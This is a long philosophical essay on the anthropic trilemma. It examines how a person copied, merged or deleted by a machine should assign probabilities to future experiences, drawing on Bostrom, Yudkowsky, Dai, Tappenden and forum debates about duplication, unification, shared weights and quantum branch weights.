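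The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. If he survives, the probability that he guessed correctly is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128), or about 93%. But if he is certain to survive, he seems entitled to be 93% sure of his guess *before* he goes to sleep, which is absurd. He could also reason that the digit is the same in every branch and that his guess has a 90% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, he will still survive in the branch where all the coins land heads, so he should expect, with 90% probability, to survive because of the coins.

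Miller and Turchin call the two methods state-dependent and path-dependent. The state-dependent method counts only the survivors who exist at the end, and it implies that the man has the power to guess digits. The path-dependent method follows him through each stage, but it makes his chances depend on a history that no outsider can work out from the final result. Miller and Turchin are uncomfortable with both methods. They also suggest that a person's future survival might already show up in present events. For example, someone who expects AI to destroy humanity might find herself in a world where a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. They concede that they have not shown how this could work. Their case also assumes that a person can ignore the branches where she dies. The lottery doesn't need this assumption, because Ruth wakes up whether she wins or loses.

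A participant in the forum debate tried to get a similar effect with the path-dependent method. An operator copies Ruth, then makes a second copy from the first. The original has half the expectation, and the two copies have a quarter each. The original is in a red room and the copies are in green rooms. The operator then merges one of the copies with the original in the red room. This leaves one instance in each colour of room, but the expectation of being in a red room has risen from 1/2 to 3/4.

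Another participant replied that there is nothing magical about this, since the operator might as well have carried one of the copies into the red room. Carrying in both would have made red certain, and nobody would have been puzzled. The lottery is different because no operator can carry a losing Ruth into the branch where her ticket won. On this view, the single winner starts with an expectation of one in a billion. Copying her divides this among a trillion instances, giving each 10⁻²¹, and merging them adds it back up to one in a billion.

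This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the procedure turns losers into winners, but defenders of the lottery argument do not claim that. They count the instances that exist at five seconds, while the objection uses a different rule, on which each instance passes on its share of expectation to its successors. That rule gave strange results for the customer with 99 copies, whose chance of being the original depended on how fast the machine worked. The participant who proposed the red and green rooms similarly complains that an outsider looking at the three instances before the merger could not tell which had a half and which had a quarter. The other participant replies that the order in which the operator made them is a physical fact about the past, which is true but does not explain why Ruth should care about that order.

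### A win at five seconds and a loss at fifteen

Yudkowsky described the procedure to Bostrom, who suggested that Ruth should anticipate winning after five seconds but losing after fifteen. She gets this answer if she counts the instances that exist at each time and ignores how they got there.

Bostrom had used the same method earlier, in a 1998 message. He imagined an experimenter who tosses two coins, looks only at the first, and is duplicated if both land heads. If every outcome occurs somewhere, three people will later remember seeing the first coin land heads. Two of them come from the case where the second coin also landed heads. Someone who remembers heads on the first toss should therefore give heads on the second a probability of 2/3.

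The trouble is that Ruth also expects to keep what she has won. Write W₅ for "Ruth has won at five seconds", L₅ for "Ruth has lost at five seconds" and W₁₅ for "Ruth has won at fifteen seconds". The law of total probability is:

P(W₁₅) = P(W₁₅ given W₅) × P(W₅) + P(W₁₅ given L₅) × P(L₅)

The merger does not take anybody's prize away, so the probability of having won at fifteen seconds, given a win at five, is about 1. A loser does not become a winner, so the probability given a loss is about 0. With the figures for five seconds, the law gives:

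P(W₁₅) = 1 × 0.999 + 0 × 0.001 = 0.999

Bostrom's answer is 0.000000001. For the equation to give that figure, Ruth would have to assume that someone who has won at five seconds has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of still having won at fifteen. But all trillion winners enter the merger with the same winning ticket, and the instance that comes out has it too.

The mismatch arises because the merger reduces the number of winners from a trillion to one without turning any of them into a loser. If nine streams join to form one river and a tenth runs to the sea by itself, a leaf dropped into a random stream has a 90% chance of coming out at the mouth of the big river. If you pick one of the two river mouths at random, you have a 50% chance of picking the big river's. Both calculations are correct, but you can't work out the first by counting mouths. Likewise, Ruth can't work out what became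 of the trillion winners at five seconds by counting the one winner at fifteen.

Dai had noticed something like this in 1997. Killing every clone at the end of the experiment should make no difference to what a volunteer believes on waking, but it would greatly change the proportions among the people left after many repetitions.

Bostrom's two figures would be consistent if merging a trillion instances ended the lives of all but one. A winner would then have only one chance in a trillion of being alive at fifteen seconds, while a loser would be sure to be alive. The probability of winning and surviving would be about 0.999 × 10⁻¹², and the probability of losing and surviving about 0.001. Given survival, a win would be about a billion times less likely than a loss, as Bostrom says. One commenter takes roughly this view and calls the message on the screen a lie, since almost everyone who reads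 it is about to be deleted. But then a person who buys a ticket should be 99.9% sure of dying within fifteen seconds, which is not what people mean by winning a lottery. The equation still fails for anyone who thinks that merging identical instances kills nobody.

### An earlier form of the conflict

The same conflict can arise without a merger. Christopher Maloney (1999) revived a puzzle that Dai had posed the year before. A woman sees the result of a coin toss, and a machine then duplicates her if it was heads. Before the toss, she should give seeing heads a probability of 1/2. If a hundred people went through this, about 50 would see heads, and after the duplication about 100 of the 150 people would remember it. So she seems to have a 2/3 chance of later remembering heads. But she is sure to go on remembering whichever result she sees, which suggests that the chance should stay at 1/2.

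A participant using the name Hal had objected to the last step. He argued that we assume memories carry over from one moment to the next because they always have, but we have no experience of copying machines, and that people should trust the mathematics in unfamiliar situations. Maloney replied that if his mind is a computational process, he would expect its memories to stay consistent, and that he could not reconcile the alternative with his feeling of being a single stream of consciousness.

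Maloney's argument is stronger here. A copying machine that works properly does not turn a memory of heads into a memory of tails, and we can know this without having used one. Hal could still deny that a person's expectations have to follow her from one moment to the next, but that denial is a claim about persons, which the arithmetic of copying does not establish.

### Does Bostrom's answer survive?

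In 2011 a contributor to the forum debate responded to Bostrom's answer by arguing that the merger was a distraction. Suppose Ruth has an even chance of winning. Whether she has won or lost, she wakes as a single instance and then goes back to sleep. Before she wakes again, the operator makes her into four instances if she has won and leaves her as one if she has lost. What should she expect for the second waking?

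| Method | The loser | Each of the four winners | Winning in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the instances at the second waking | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Divide the winner's share among her copies | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Counting gives an 80% chance of a win. The law of total probability gives 50%, because Ruth has an even chance of winning at the first waking and her result cannot change after that. The contributor concludes that anyone who lets the number of copies raise their expectation of an outcome already has Bostrom's problem, and that the merger only makes it more dramatic.

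The contributor then offers three ways to avoid this conclusion, depending on how Ruth thinks of her future. She might believe that she will continue as exactly one of the instances, even if nobody can tell which. Then the extra winners are mostly other people, and her chance of winning stays at 50%. If she instead regards all the copies as her future, she has a 50% chance of becoming four people, which is different from an 80% chance of becoming one of them. On both of these views, the operator cannot improve her chances by copying her.

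An instance that has just woken for the second time and doesn't know the result may be 80% sure that she has won, because four of the five instances she might be are winners. The contributor sees no conflict between this and Ruth's earlier 50%. A person picked at random is likely to come from a larger family than average, but it doesn't follow that she will have a large family herself. In the same way, an instance can have reason to think that she is one of many without Ruth having had reason to expect to become one of many, but the lottery argument treats the two as the same.

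The remaining way out is the one that supports Bostrom. Ruth might take "How likely am I to have won?" to mean "What proportion of my instances at that time will have won?" Then the equation that seemed to refute him needs correcting. To find the probability for fifteen seconds, she should not use the proportion of instances that had won at five seconds. She should use the proportion of instances *at fifteen seconds* that have a win in their past. That is one in a billion, so the corrected equation is:

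P(W₁₅) = 1 × 0.000000001 + 0 × 0.999999999 = 0.000000001

The law of total probability holds. It seemed to fail because Ruth used a figure for a crowd that existed at one time in an equation about a different crowd.

This removes the inconsistency from Bostrom's answer if Ruth only wants a pair of proportions. But she probably wanted to know what would happen to her over the whole fifteen seconds. In any history she can have, she either wins and stays a winner or loses and stays a loser. Whatever probability she gives the winning history, whether 99.9% or one in a billion, must be her probability of having won at both five and fifteen seconds. She therefore can't consistently expect to be a winner at five seconds and a loser at fifteen.

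Bostrom's answer is therefore consistent only for someone who does not ask how likely each history is. Such a person can say what proportion of her instances will be looking at a winning ticket at any given moment, but can't combine these proportions into an expectation about one continuing life. Yudkowsky objected that Ruth would have to stop treating her expectations at different times as parts of a single calculation, and the corrected equation does not resolve this objection.

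## Whether identical copies count more than once

Ruth's 99.9% chance of winning came from counting each of the trillion identical winners separately. If they count as one, winning has a weight of a billionth at five seconds, and the operator's extra copies do not increase it.

A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* thinks the question is trivial, because two copies of a program are two instances of one pattern, and whether they amount to more experience depends on what someone means by "experience". Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that the question is about more than the meaning of a word. He imagines two atom-for-atom identical brains, each of which would produce a certain experience by itself. On the duplication view, they produce two separate but identical experiences, while on the unification view they produce one experience with two physical bases. Bostrom leaves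 aside how many *people* there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one.

### A copy in pain and an infinite universe

Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If duplication is true, copying it will create more pain, which is a strong reason not to do it, whereas if unification is true, it will create no additional pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.

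A commenter on Dai's post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009) regards two synchronised copies as one individual in two places, and thinks that having two is worse only because they might drift apart. This view is consistent, but it implies that torturing a thousand synchronised copies does no more harm than torturing one, until something such as a difference in wall colour makes their experiences diverge.

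Cosmological data suggest that space is infinite, and random processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state. If so, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere. Under unification, nobody could then cause a pain or prevent one, because that exact pain would exist anyway. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that our actions affect which experiences exist, and he takes this as a reason to accept duplication.

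Duplication also has a problem if the universe already contains infinitely many pains of a certain kind, because adding one does not make the total larger. But a supporter of duplication can at least say that a torturer has caused a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

Bostrom also argues that unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 K because of faulty instruments or hallucinations. If the true temperature is 2.7 K, far more observers read 2.7 K than 3.1 K, so someone who reads 2.7 K has reason to trust it. But under unification, each precise experience occurs only once, no matter how many brains have it. Experiences of reading 3.1 K would be as common as those of reading 2.7 K whatever the truth was, so a reading would be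 no evidence of the true temperature. Yudkowsky has a similar worry about Boltzmann brains, presumably because ordinary experiences would no longer outnumber freak ones.

One commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* tries to keep this evidence without giving extra weight to the trillion winners. Copies on a computer share their memories and inputs, so a complete description of the world needs to include them only once. The commenter suggests that they therefore count once, while a matching brain that arose by chance in a distant galaxy counts separately, because neither brain carries information about the other. Yudkowsky calls this progress, because real people would then outweigh Boltzmann brains. But it does not help with the first argument, since a deliberate copy of a brain in pain would still add nothing.

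### One mind with many bodies

Arnold Zuboff was the only philosopher Bostrom found defending unification in print. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs. Surgeons swap a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeat this until all the matter has changed sides. If you are the brain on the left, no single swap seems to move you, yet at the end you are on the right. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along.

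Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one at each end of the table. The number of experiences is the same whether the brains have changed places or only exchanged their matter. This seems right, because Zuboff's argument is about where a *person* is, not how many experiences there are.

In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, Tappenden (2017) develops the idea that one mind can have many bodies. He imagines an observer called Hydra, whose body consists of matching bodies in many distant regions of an infinite universe. When she refers to her apparatus, she means the set of matching apparatuses in those regions, which has whatever properties all its members share. If each one has a mass of one kilogram, so does her apparatus, even though all of them together would be far heavier. If her box contains a duck in some regions and a rabbit in others, for her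 it contains neither in particular until she opens it. Her bodies then receive different images, and she divides into one mind that sees a duck and another that sees a rabbit.

No signal connects these bodies, and a speaker in a dialogue by Leibniz called a similar idea a "manifest absurdity". Tappenden answers that if a mind arises from the structure of a brain, brains with the same structure can share a mind just as they share a shape. He is right that functionalism leaves this open. If a hundred pianists play the same sonata, we can count one sonata or a hundred performances. A functionalist still has to decide whether an experience is more like the sonata or a performance, and the example of the copy in pain suggests it is more like a performance.

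Even on Tappenden's view, the number of bodies can affect what someone should expect. Suppose Dr Evil has one matching body on the moon and two on Earth. On this view there is only one Dr Evil, and he will divide when he opens the door and sees the landscape. Tappenden argues that his view still agrees with the indifference principle in such cases, so Dr Evil should have a credence of two thirds that he will see the Earth. For quantum branches, Tappenden uses the weights from quantum mechanics. If we apply this to Ruth, the winning branch keeps its weight of a billionth even though the operator makes a trillion bodies after a win.

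### What extra copies are worth

Dai's post offers a different reason to doubt that a trillion copies count for a trillion. Suppose you live in a simulation, and 100 servers each run an identical copy of it. The servers are so reliable that the copies will never diverge, but the organisation that maintains them is running out of money. Under option A, it shuts down 99 of the servers. Under option B, it makes a bet with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options save one server on average, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Dai would still choose A, because losing extra copies does not seem to matter much as long as one survives.

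One commenter attributes this to ordinary caution, since many people prefer a certain gain to a 1% chance of one a hundred times larger. Another replies that people are cautious about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. Caution therefore explains the choice of A only if people already think later copies are worth less than the first.

In a better objection, somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. Option A then leaves 51 copies, while option B leaves either 150 or 50, an average of 51. Survival is no longer at stake, so it seems more reasonable not to mind which option the organisation takes. People may therefore prefer A in the original case because they dread extinction, not because they think the hundredth copy is worthless. Still, another commenter argues that we value variety, since if only two could live out of nine identical Bobs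 and one Alice, most of us would save Alice and one Bob.

Dai asks whether the preference for A comes from believing that identical copies share one experience, or that two identical experiences are not worth twice as much as one. Someone could hold the second belief and still accept the lottery argument. A reader may see no point in owning three copies of a novel, but the extra copies make her three times as likely to pick that novel if she takes a book from her shelf in the dark. Similarly, Ruth could think that a trillion identical moments of joy are no better than one, and still strongly expect to have one. A commenter on the post draws the same distinction, noting that Dai's problem disappears once the copies differ, but the lottery puzzle remains.

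*MWI, copies and probability* (Roko, 2010) imagines throwing a grenade at Sly, a forum member who had said that he put no value on copies that never interact with him. A quantum event decides, with equal chances, whether the grenade kills Sly or pays him $100. Both results occur in some branch, so the Sly who gets the money has lost only a copy and should be grateful. Roko finds this absurd and concludes that we have strong reason to care about our copies. But one commenter replies that people would feel the same about a grenade with an ordinary random trigger, which makes no copies of anyone. Sly objects because he might have died, and he can do so without any opinion about the value of copies.

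### Splitting a computer by degrees

If duplication is right, one experience must become two at some point during the copying. To find that point, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program in a simulated world:

1. Current flows along the wires as the program runs.
2. Somebody imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire, which no current happens to cross.
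3. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. The engineer separates the two halves and moves them far apart.

At the end, two computers are running the same program. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving the insulated halves changes only where they are, so the second experience must appear at step 3. Before then, no current crossed the plane, but it *would* have if something had blocked the upper half of a wire. After step 3, each half would respond separately to whatever happened to it.

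Bostrom can use this to answer the commenter who compared merging to peeling spare atoms off a computer with thick wires. Before the peeling, the two sets of atoms make up one computer because they cannot diverge. Two machines a metre apart count as two because they could diverge, even if they never do.

The engineer could also insulate the computer one component at a time. If the two halves of a logic gate work separately but rejoin before the next gate, only one tiny step happens twice, which is far too little to produce an experience. As the engineer separates more consecutive gates, the separated stretch eventually becomes large enough to produce some experience by itself. Only that part of the experience then exists twice.

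In a stranger case, Bostrom supposes that the engineer insulates every component at once with a sheet so thin that a signal can still cross it with probability *P* at any given time. If *P* is 1 there is one computer, and if *P* is 0 there are two. For values in between, signals usually cross often enough to keep the halves working together. But very rarely, by chance, no signal would cross anywhere during a whole run, and the halves would work separately throughout. If running a program takes a certain reliability as well as the right sequence of states, the halves would be two computers only to some degree, because reliability comes in degrees. Bostrom asks whether there could then be, say, 1.78 experiences.

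The same question arises without duplication, in a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time. A run of 1,000 operations would be error-free about once in 23,000 attempts, and in such a run the computer would pass through exactly the same states as a reliable one. If the gates produced pure noise, even an error-free run would be an accident that only looked like the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience disappears at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. It can't disappear piece by piece either, because every part of the program is equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of experience shrinks smoothly as reliability falls, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind.

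If the quantity of a pain fell from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain would feel exactly the same. There would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two people do. This gives Bostrom a reply to Chalmers, who doubted that consciousness could fade unnoticed as tiny machines replaced a person's neurons. If only the quantity of experience fell, the person would have no change to notice. Bostrom claims only that this possibility weakens Chalmers's argument, not that it would happen.

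One could accept that the change is gradual and still reject fractions of a mind. Mist turns into rain with no exact boundary, but we don't describe the stages in between as fractions of a shower. Bostrom allows that the number of experiences might be indeterminate in such cases, and suggests that fractions would then be a way to make our concept of a mind more precise.

If Ruth's anticipation follows the amount of experience, and that amount can be fractional, then her expectations would depend, oddly, on errors that no computer ever made. She should expect an outcome more strongly if the operator will run her on more reliable chips after it, even if the cheaper chips would happen to make no errors.

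### See something different, then forget it

Accepting unification may not stop the lottery procedure, because the operator can use Yudkowsky's variant, in which the winners see slightly different scenes and forget them before the merger. For example, the "You won!" screen could have a row of 40 small lights underneath, each either on or off. That gives 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, which is enough for every winner to see a different one.

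While the winners look at the lights, they have a trillion different experiences. Under unification each one counts, so the chance of winning is 99.9% again. Once the winners have forgotten the lights, they count as one, and the chance falls to one in a billion. It falls before the merger, while a trillion machines are still running. Unification was meant to make the number of machines irrelevant, but it makes Ruth's chance of winning depend on whether the winners remember 40 lights.

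A supporter of unification could say that such small differences hardly count. One commenter on Dai's post proposes that extra copies matter only to the extent that they contain different information. The proposal is about value, but the lottery would fail if the same rule governed anticipation. If Ruth's state takes up 10¹⁵ bits and each extra winner adds 40, the trillion winners add about 4 × 10¹³ bits to the first, or 4% of a mind. Together they would count as 1.04 Ruths.

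The operator could respond by choosing scenes that set off longer and more varied thoughts, if the winners could forget those too. The rule also has an ugly consequence if it applies to value, as the commenter intended. If a torturer ran a second copy of his victim in a room with a different clock, the second copy's suffering would count for almost nothing.

The forum post *Are you more real if you're really forgetful* considers agents that ignore fine detail, so that many slightly different physical instances correspond to the same agent. If a mind's weight adds up over its instances, a more forgetful agent has more weight. A commenter objects that no theorem about consistent choice requires anyone to add up their copies this way.

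### Sharing one weight

A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* asks whether copies could divide the weight of the instance they came from, while minds that arose independently would each add their own. If so, copying Ruth would not increase her weight, but accurate observers in an infinite universe could still outweigh mistaken ones.

Copying the winner then doesn't make a win any more likely. The trillion copies split the win's weight of 10⁻⁹, so each has 10⁻²¹, and merging them adds these shares back up to 10⁻⁹.

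| Stage after a win | Duplication, counting afresh at each stage | Unification, with different lights | Shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winners look at the lights | 99.9% | 99.9% | One in a billion |
| They have forgotten the lights | 99.9% | One in a billion | One in a billion |
| The operator has merged them | One in a billion | One in a billion | One in a billion |

The figures are Ruth's chances of having won. They stay the same throughout the last column, so she can expect a winner to stay a winner without violating the law of total probability.

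Quantum branching already works like this. In quantum mechanics, each branch has a number called an amplitude, and the branch's weight is the square of the amplitude's size. Roko compares the branches to those of a tree, which get thinner as they divide but, bundled together, would be as thick as the trunk.

Tappenden discusses a case from Sebens and Carroll that has the same structure as Wallace's example of a heads branch that splits again. A measurement splits Alice's branch into "up" and "down" with equal weights, but she has not yet seen the result. Bob's device then measures a second particle in the "up" branch, splitting that branch in two without affecting Alice or her particle. Counting branches equally would raise her probability of "up" from 1/2 to 2/3, while using the weights would keep it at 1/2.

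In theory, branches could also merge inside a large quantum computer. Yudkowsky points out that if Ruth split into a trillion quantum branches there and then merged, her total weight would stay the same throughout. He finds it remarkable that the only kind of branching we have experienced behaves in just the way that would avoid his puzzle.

However, he sees no obvious way to write similar rules for copied programs. The number of processors can change, and an operator can move them from one mind to another. Suppose Tom runs on 1,000 machines and Ruth on one, and the operator wipes 999 of Tom's machines and loads Ruth onto them. If weight belongs to machines, Ruth now has 1,000 times as much as before, and the operator could rig her lottery by moving hardware to her after a win. If weight belongs to minds, Ruth has the same weight as before, spread over 1,000 machines, and nothing on any machine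 shows how small its share is. Physicists can test the weights of quantum branches by repeating a measurement and counting the results, but nobody has a comparable test for the shares of a copied program.

### Identical copies with unequal shares

The sharing rule can give identical instances different weights. Suppose the operator again copies Ruth and then copies her copy. The instance on the first machine has a share of 1/2, and the other two have 1/4 each. (*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* uses the same repeated halving to give the customer with 99 copies a chance of 0.5⁹⁹.) If all three wake with their cameras off, none can tell which one she is. The indifference principle gives each possibility a credence of 1/3, as does Sebens and Carroll's argument about swapping matching laboratories.

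Suppose each of the three instances pays 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if she is on the first machine. Together they pay $1.50 and get back $1. If we weight their results by their shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the bet is fair, because the first instance's 50-cent gain counts as 25 cents and the other two losses count as 12.5 cents each. But to accept this, we have to believe that losing 50 cents matters half as much when it happens to the second or third instance as when it happens to the first, even though they differ only in the order in which the operator made the copies.

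One could repair the rule by pooling the weight of all identical instances and dividing it equally, which gives the three instances 1/3 each. But this brings back the lottery problem. The draw can be treated as a billion branches of equal weight, one containing a trillion winners and each of the others a single loser. If everyone wakes with her eyes closed, winners and losers are identical until they look at the screen. There are about a thousand winners for every loser, so equal division gives the winners 99.9% of the weight. The sharing rule can avoid this problem only if an instance's share depends on how she came to exist, which means allowing identical instances to have unequal shares.

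Quantum mechanics also gives unequal weights to observers who cannot tell their branches apart, and a defender could cite this as a precedent. But those weights are part of a theory that experiments have confirmed. The three Ruths are in a single branch, so quantum mechanics gives no reason to weight them differently.

### Merging or deleting

Suppose the operator keeps one of the trillion winners and deletes the rest instead of merging them. The winners are identical, so the surviving program is bit for bit the same as the merged one would have been. Under the sharing rule, the merged winner has a weight of 10⁻⁹, but the survivor of the deletion has only her own share of 10⁻²¹, unless she also receives the others' shares.

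If a deleted copy's share of subjective probability is lost, then deleting an identical copy is as bad as a real risk of death. With two instances, deleting one would give Ruth an even chance of dying. The operator could remove that risk by first comparing the programs bit by bit, even though the same program would remain either way. If the operator compared only half of the bits and copied the rest from one machine, it is hard to say how much of the other instance's share this would save.

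The copper computer shows that merging and deleting can differ only in the order of two steps. Suppose insulation still separates its two halves. If the engineer removes the insulation and then shaves away the lower half of every wire, the two instances merge and the computer then loses some spare metal. If the engineer shaves away the lower half first and then removes the insulation, one instance is deleted. Both procedures leave the same computer with thin wires.

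Bostrom's account supports a distinction here, since removing the insulation lets the halves affect each other again. But the distinction concerns how many experiences there were during the process. Once the engineer has finished, Bostrom's account would count one experience in either case, so it gives no reason to think that the experience in one case has more weight than the experience in the other.

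The alternative is that a deleted instance's share passes to an identical survivor. Merging and deleting then have the same effect, and Ruth still gains nothing from the lottery. The rule needs a strict limit, because if the share could pass to *any* of Ruth's successors, she could have the operator delete every instance that lost, and all her weight would pass to the winner. But if only an exact duplicate can receive the share, a stray difference of one bit determines whether an instance's whole share survives.

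Another commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* suggests working out what Ruth should expect by starting from her deaths. We list every point at which an instance of her dies, choose one at random in proportion to the quantum weight of its branch, and then choose at random among the paths that lead there. If the operator merges the trillion winners, they share one death, so the merger exactly cancels the effect of the copying. If the operator deletes the extra winners, each deletion is a separate death, and their total weight is about 10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000. Ruth should then be 99.9% sure of winning and dying within seconds. Her chance of winning and surviving is about 10⁻⁹ ÷ 1,000, or one in a trillion.

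| Rule | Chance of being the surviving winner after a merger | Chance after deleting all but one |
|---|---|---|
| Count the instances that exist at the time | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Shared weight, lost on deletion | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²¹ |
| Shared weight, passed to an exact duplicate | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Work backwards from each death | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |

Two of these rules give the same figure for both procedures, as one might expect when the resulting programs are identical. But if Ruth counts the instances that exist at the time, her chance of having won drops from 99.9% to one in a billion when the extra winners are removed. Passing shares to exact duplicates avoids that drop, but a winner who has noticed one more light than the other winners did would lose her share if the operator deleted her just before she forgot it, because she would not yet be an exact duplicate.

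## Whether there is a fact about what one will experience next

Every rule for dividing weight gives Ruth a chance of seeing a win. The rules give different figures, but all of them depend on there being a fact about what *she* will see next. Someone who denies that there is such a fact can reject the lottery argument without choosing between the rules.

### No thread between experiences

The third response in *The Anthropic Trilemma* is to deny that there is a fact about what one will experience next. On this view, some experiences resemble earlier ones and result from them, but nothing else joins them into a single life. In five seconds there will be somebody with Yudkowsky's memories and somebody with the memories of the singer Britney Spears. It is meaningless to ask which of them the present Yudkowsky will become, because all three are different people.

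Parfit held that when a person divides, the question "Would I be either of them?" is empty. The strict form of the denial says there is no fact about what one will experience next, even for someone who sits in a chair for five seconds and doesn't divide. The denier agrees that each of the trillion winners remembers buying Ruth's ticket when they read their screens, and that nearly every branch contains a Ruth who has lost. On this view, there is no further fact about whether Ruth herself will see a win. The 99.9% was never the probability of anything, so there is no need to explain why the merger seems to reduce it.

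The contributor who devised the case of the 99 copies defends a milder version, in which anticipation works well in ordinary life, where a person has one successor at a time, but has no defined value once somebody starts copying people. The contributor compares anticipation to the concept of life. A person is alive and a rock is not, but there may be no single right answer to whether a virus is alive, or whether a beehive is one organism or many, because life is not a basic feature of the world.

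To check whether this leaves anything out, the contributor asks whether any well-defined question remains unanswered, and tries four:

- Could you wake up tomorrow as Britney Spears? Only if the atoms in her brain rearranged themselves to hold your memories and personality, which is hardly likely. If every atom stays where it is, nothing has happened that could count as your becoming her.
- Can copying and merging win a lottery? No, because at the end the ticket has still won in only a tiny fraction of the branches.
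- Is 1/3 the right answer for Sleeping Beauty? Yes, because two thirds of her wakings occur in the branch where she wakes twice.
- Are you a Boltzmann brain? Probably not, because most of the patterns that match you arose in a lawful way.

The last answer assumes what the physicists are worried about. A commenter points out that in a universe that lasts forever, most of the patterns that match you seem to be Boltzmann brains.

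The answers about Sleeping Beauty and the lottery are also hard to combine, because the contributor counts wakings for Beauty but branches for the lottery. If we counted wakings in the lottery too, about 99.9% of Ruth's instances at five seconds would see a win. The contributor could reply that both counts are correct and answer different questions. That is consistent, but it makes the test easier to pass than it looks, because the contributor can say the question was not well defined whenever somebody asks for one figure and there are two.

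Another participant in the forum debate thinks that there must be a definite answer about what one will experience next, because someone who went through many copying experiments would observe some frequency of results. The reply is that an outsider can already say which instances will remember which frequencies. Suppose the operator copies Ruth, shows red to one instance and green to the other, and then repeats this with every instance. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, instances, of which 252 remember seeing red exactly five times and one remembers seeing only red. Someone who denies that there is a fact about what one will experience next would say that a complete list of these memories answers everything, but Ruth could read that list beforehand and still want to know what to expect.

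### The cliff, the lottery and the quantum coin

Yudkowsky accepts that "What will I see next?" may be a confused question, since nobody can answer it, but he gives three reasons for doubting that it is about nothing real.

He says that even if he were purely selfish, he couldn't jump off a cliff and take comfort in the thought that a different person would hit the ground. Several commenters reply that selfishness doesn't require a thread of experience. A selfish man can care about the later person who will have his memories and character and whose state will result from his own, and that is the person who would hit the ground. One commenter adds that we can't choose which connection produces this concern, because natural selection has probably fixed it.

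But resemblance alone can't explain selfishness. If you woke up as one of two copies and heard that somebody was about to throw one of you off a cliff, you would much rather it was the other one, just as each instance in the red and green rooms wanted the other to be tortured. Yet both of you are equally like the person who will fall. Some commenters call this preference an instinct that misfires in a situation evolution didn't prepare us for. The denier doesn't have to call it a mistake, because selfish concern may follow causal descent as well as resemblance, and the person who falls will have developed out of only one of the copies. The cliff is therefore a reason to think that selfish concern requires some special relation to a later person, but not that the relation must be a thread.

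Yudkowsky imagines deciding that only future people who win the lottery will count as him. He expects that he would still wake up the next day, look at the losing numbers and wonder what went wrong. If personal continuity were a matter of definition, he says, a poor man could define himself as continuing in Bill Gates.

One commenter answers that we can redefine anything. If we called a steel beam a "ham sandwich", we could truly say that a ham sandwich supports hundreds of pounds, but it would no longer taste good. Similarly, a man who redefines himself as a lottery winner will probably feel no special concern for the people who now fit the definition. Another commenter says that whatever Yudkowsky resolved, a few later versions of him will have won and most will have lost, and can't see why anyone would expect a resolution to change that.

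Yudkowsky replies that what he sees next seems to follow a rule that doesn't depend on what he cares about, and that he wants to know how the rule works. The denier can accept such a rule but would word it differently, saying that physical laws determine what each later person sees and that nearly all the later people who remember making the resolution see losing numbers. The story of the disappointed loser fits both descriptions.

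The quantum example is harder to answer. Yudkowsky is confident that he would see plenty of tails in a hundred tosses of a quantum coin, even if he cared only about the branches in which it lands heads. Physicists calculate the chances of quantum results with the Born rule, which sets each result's probability equal to the weight of its branch. Yudkowsky asks whether that rule could really be just a fact about how much we care about each branch.

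Suppose each toss of a quantum coin splits the world into a heads branch with 90% of the weight and a tails branch with 10%. After a hundred tosses there are 2¹⁰⁰ branches, and in most of them the coin has landed heads about 50 times. But physicists who run such devices find about 90 heads. They would find this whatever they wanted, so neither the number of branches nor anybody's preferences seems to explain it.

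Dai suggests that other parts of reality may contain beings who expect results in different proportions, but that those parts have much less weight if simpler things weigh more. Dai is undecided about whether this weighting is an objective fact or reflects how much we care about each part. Another commenter argues that because we care about the outcomes that are likely at the scale of everyday life, we should care about quantum branches in whatever proportions agree with that. A person could use this argument to decide how to act, but it doesn't explain why the physicists keep finding 90 heads.

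Yudkowsky notices that the example concerns how much weight an experience has at a given moment, not what connects one experience with the next. Someone could therefore accept that quantum branches have objective weights and still deny that anything connects successive experiences. The example counts strongly against the view that expectation depends only on what we care about. It gives much weaker support to the claim that Ruth has a personal future, and it provides no weights for copies of a program.

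### The colour Freya sees

Jones and Müller use their first thought experiment to show which fact is missing. In it, Freya's copies wake in a blue room and a green one, and later lose their memories of the colours and merge. Before she is copied, Freya wonders which colour she will see.

In an ordinary experiment, by contrast, the experimenters toss a coin and carry the sleeping Freya into the blue room after heads or the green room after tails. A physicist can describe the colour she sees as a single random variable *c*, meaning a quantity that takes one value in each possible outcome. It is green in half of the outcomes, so her probability of seeing green is 1/2.

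With the copying device there are two variables, *c*₁ for the colour one copy sees and *c*₂ for the colour the other sees. In every run, *c*₁ is blue and *c*₂ is green, so neither is uncertain. To get back to a single *c*, the physicist would need a rule for choosing between the two copies, but both say they are Freya. Defining *c* would mean solving the problem of personal identity, for which classical physics has no solution.

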